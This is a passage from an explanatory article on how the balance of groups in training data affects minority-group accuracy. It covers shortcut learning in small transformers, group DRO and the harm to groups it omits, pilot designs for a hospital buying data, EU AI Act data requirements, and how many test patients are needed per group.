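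Raising $p$ from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the first factor from 0.64 to 0.25. For rules of length 1, the error falls from 2.56 to 1.00 if they point in opposite directions, and from 0.17 to 0.07 if they are 30 degrees apart. Discarding leaves only 40% of the records in both cases, so a small gain may not make up for the loss of precision. Some of the benefit can also come from having fewer records of any kind, because a network with about as many hidden units as examples is at the peak in risk that Nakkiran described for least squares, and removing records moves it away from that peak.

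The paper also examines whether larger networks are worse for minorities. The 2022 abstract states that making the network larger always helps the minority in this setting. In the journal version, Roy, Maity and colleagues (2025) claim more cautiously that it helps or does no harm, for ordinary training with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. In a purely linear model with little noise, however, more parameters made predictions for the minority worse. In a classification version, more parameters helped the minority when the angle between the rules was less than 90 degrees and hurt it when the angle was greater. Maity and colleagues warn against treating a larger model as a remedy, since discarding examples and group DRO are far more effective.

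### When imbalance helps a network drop a shortcut

Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the true rule. A network that recognises water birds by the water behind them has learned a shortcut. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a task on which the usual advice for avoiding shortcuts fails. That advice is to balance the data until the feature no longer predicts the label.

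Each example is a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label is whether their sum is odd or even. The shortcut is whether the largest number is odd or even. For the list 3, 8, 14, 5, 7, the sum is 37 and the largest number is 14, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Chou and Hoang trained small transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, on 16,384 lists. They varied the proportion of lists on which the shortcut was right but kept the total fixed, so this was reallocation. A run counted as a success if the network at some point labelled all 2,048 test lists correctly, and the shortcut was wrong on every one of those lists. The table shows the success rate over 30 runs. (An attention head is the part of a layer that combines information from different positions in the list.)

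| Network | Shortcut right on 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

The two-layer networks did best when only 10% of the lists contradicted the shortcut. Chou and Hoang suggest that the network first learns the shortcut, after which the lists that fit it have almost no loss and hardly affect training, so the exceptions dominate. In two-layer networks with two heads, when the shortcut held for 90% of the lists, the training signal from the exceptions was on average 17 times as strong as that from the other lists at the end of training. In one-layer networks with one head it was nine times as strong, but these networks kept using the shortcut, perhaps because they lacked the capacity to learn a second rule.

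A simpler explanation may be that the network has no easy first step in balanced data, because no single number in the list gives any information about whether the sum is odd. A shortcut rewards the network for telling odd numbers from even ones, which the true rule also requires. Results from another task fit either explanation. The label was the remainder when the sum is divided by three, and the shortcut was the first number's remainder, which matches the label a third of the time by chance. Two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in 93% of runs when the shortcut was right on 15% of lists, in none when it was right on 33%, and in 90% when it was right on 50%.

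The result is fragile. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks reached a perfect score at a 90% shortcut, but 15 of them later lost it. When the numbers ran only from 0 to 10, the same networks succeeded in every run on balanced data. On a harder task with remainders, a one-layer network did better than any two-layer one. Chou and Hoang compared mixes of data but did not test reweighting, discarding or group DRO. Their experiments show that a balanced mix isn't always the easiest to learn from, but they don't justify leaving a medical dataset unbalanced.

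### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, chooses the model whose worst group risk is as low as possible:

$$\min_f\ \max_g\ R_g(f).$$

During training, group DRO keeps raising the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss, so nobody has to choose the weights in advance. In the earlier example of one predictor for groups with slopes of 1 and 2, it would settle on the compromise that gives both groups the same risk.

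A group can also have the highest loss because its labels are noisy, and no model can remove that noise. If the noise variance is 2.2 in the minority and 1 in the majority, group DRO picks the slope that best fits the minority and gives the majority no weight.

Group DRO also protects only the groups on its list. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that leaving a group off the list can raise its risk above that of ordinary training. Any division of a population contains at least one group for which, if it is omitted, some solution of group DRO has a higher risk than ordinary training has, unless ordinary training was already optimal for the listed groups. The theorem does not imply that every omitted group suffers.

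The harm can arise with just three groups, each with equal noise and one measurement with mean 0 and variance 1. Their true slopes are 0, 1 and −1, and their shares are 80%, 10% and 10%. Ordinary training gives a slope of 0, but group DRO gives 0.5 if the list contains only the first two groups.

| Group | Share | Error with ordinary training | Error with group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 0, listed | 80% | 0 | 0.25 |
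| Slope 1, listed | 10% | 1 | 0.25 |
| Slope −1, omitted | 10% | 1 | 2.25 |

Error falls by three quarters for the worst listed group but more than doubles for the omitted group. An audit using the same list would show only the improvement.

Gourabathina and colleagues propose a correction that needs no group labels. It finds the directions in a network's features where confident mistakes concentrate and adjusts the predictions only along those directions. Worst-group accuracy rose by 6.1 percentage points from 72.1% on intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV, and by 0.9 points from 93.3% on a registry of heart patients.

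### What to estimate before buying data

The mean and covariance of each group's inputs help determine the value of new records, and a hospital can calculate them without waiting for outcomes. If a linear model is reasonable, the hospital can then use the trace formula to predict how any mix of groups would change the part of each group's risk that comes from noisy labels. For images, the same calculation on a network's internal features gives at best a rough guide.

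The remaining checks require outcome data. The hospital can train on 250, 500 and 1,000 existing records, keeping the mix of groups the same, to see whether a group's loss is still falling. If the loss has levelled off, more records of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the hospital may need a better measurement or a more flexible model. Training on one group and testing on the other gives an early indication of whether the groups follow the same rule, but the model may also do poorly because it has never seen similar inputs. The hospital should also estimate how noisy each group's labels are and how much a record from each group costs. The formulas for dividing a budget between groups that follow different rules use these estimates.

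The least-squares bound from Bachoc and colleagues is a reason to estimate the minority's likely influence on the fitted model as well. If the minority is so small and narrow that it barely changes the model, buying a modest amount of additional minority data won't fix that.

### A pilot with several shares

A pilot can test these predictions before the hospital commits most of its money. Suppose it has plenty of majority records and has bought enough minority records to use 300 for training. It first sets aside a fixed test set for each group, containing patients who never appear in training, and then trains the same kind of model on each of these sets:

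| Majority records | Minority records | Total | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 900 | 300 | 1,200 | 25% |
| 1,100 | 100 | 1,200 | 8% |

The four sets of 1,000 records show the effect of changing the mix of groups while keeping the total fixed. The two sets of 1,200 start from the same 900 majority and 100 minority records; one adds 200 majority records and the other adds 200 minority records. If both additions help the minority equally, the hospital should buy whichever records are cheaper. Comparing 700 + 300 with 900 + 300 shows how much the extra majority records help the minority.

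Within each group, the proportion of patients with each outcome should stay the same across the training mixes, because otherwise the pilot tests a change in labels as well as in the group's share. If the overall outcome rate still varies between mixes, the hospital should calibrate each model to the hospital's own patients before comparing accuracy. It should repeat each mix with several random draws of patients and several random starts for training, and report each group's loss as well as its accuracy.

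Training also has to run long enough. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with a minority of about 3%, Bachoc and colleagues trained a network on the majority alone and then continued with all the images. The weights moved by only 0.6% of their total length, but this took about 469 more passes through the data. Someone who stopped a pilot after 50 passes might wrongly conclude that the minority examples made no difference.

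A pilot is better for choosing between a few mixes than for finding the exact best share. Rolf and colleagues could not determine that share from their pilot samples of book reviews. If the differences in performance are small, the hospital should confirm its choice on patients whose data were not used to make it.

### What European law requires

Developers may also have legal duties about their data. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many used in medicine, lending and recruitment. Its current wording requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke. The data must have appropriate statistical properties, where applicable for the groups the system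 will be used on, and must take account of the place and setting of use. Developers must also look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, take measures against them, and identify data gaps that prevent compliance.

Article 10 does not require equal shares, a minimum share or equal accuracy for any group. A dataset with 10% minority patients could be representative for a hospital where 10% of patients belong to that group, though that alone would not show that the model works well for them. The text does not forbid oversampling, and it allows several datasets to meet the requirements together. A developer could therefore use a pilot to justify an unequal mix, but regulators and courts could interpret "sufficiently representative" differently.

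These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July 2026, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

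The same law moved the permission to use sensitive data from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and widened it. Developers and users of AI systems may exceptionally process data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must protect the records and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Without such data, a developer often can't calculate a group's risk.

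### Minority records for testing

Even if minority records don't help train the model, a hospital needs them to measure how well it works for that group. In least squares, the best training share for a narrow minority was zero, but only if both groups followed the same rule and had equally noisy labels. Checking those assumptions requires data from minority patients with known outcomes.

Group labels in the validation set can matter more than rebalancing the training data. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues normally used worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set to choose training settings and decide when to stop. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training and by 10.4 points for training on data where examples had been discarded to make the groups equal in size. When they used group labels for validation, discarding examples raised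 worst-group accuracy by only 5.3 points on average over ordinary training.

Measuring a model's accuracy on a group often takes more patients than people expect. If a model is right about 80% of the group, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 6.3 percentage points with 40 test patients, 2.3 with 300 and 0.9 with 2,000. When a hospital compares two models on the same patients, only the patients on whom one model is right and the other wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If they make up 10% of the total, the hospital needs about 1,960 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two percentage points at the usual 5% significance level.

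A test set that mirrors the population is therefore inefficient for this purpose. With a minority of 10%, it would need 19,600 patients to include 1,960 from the minority. Sampling each group separately avoids this, and the hospital can still calculate the population average by weighting the majority result by 0.9 and the minority result by 0.1.

A hospital with only 100 minority records can use cross-validation to both train and test on every record. It trains on four fifths of the records, tests on the rest and repeats this until every record has been tested once. The standard error for the group is still about four points, so the hospital could miss a serious problem.
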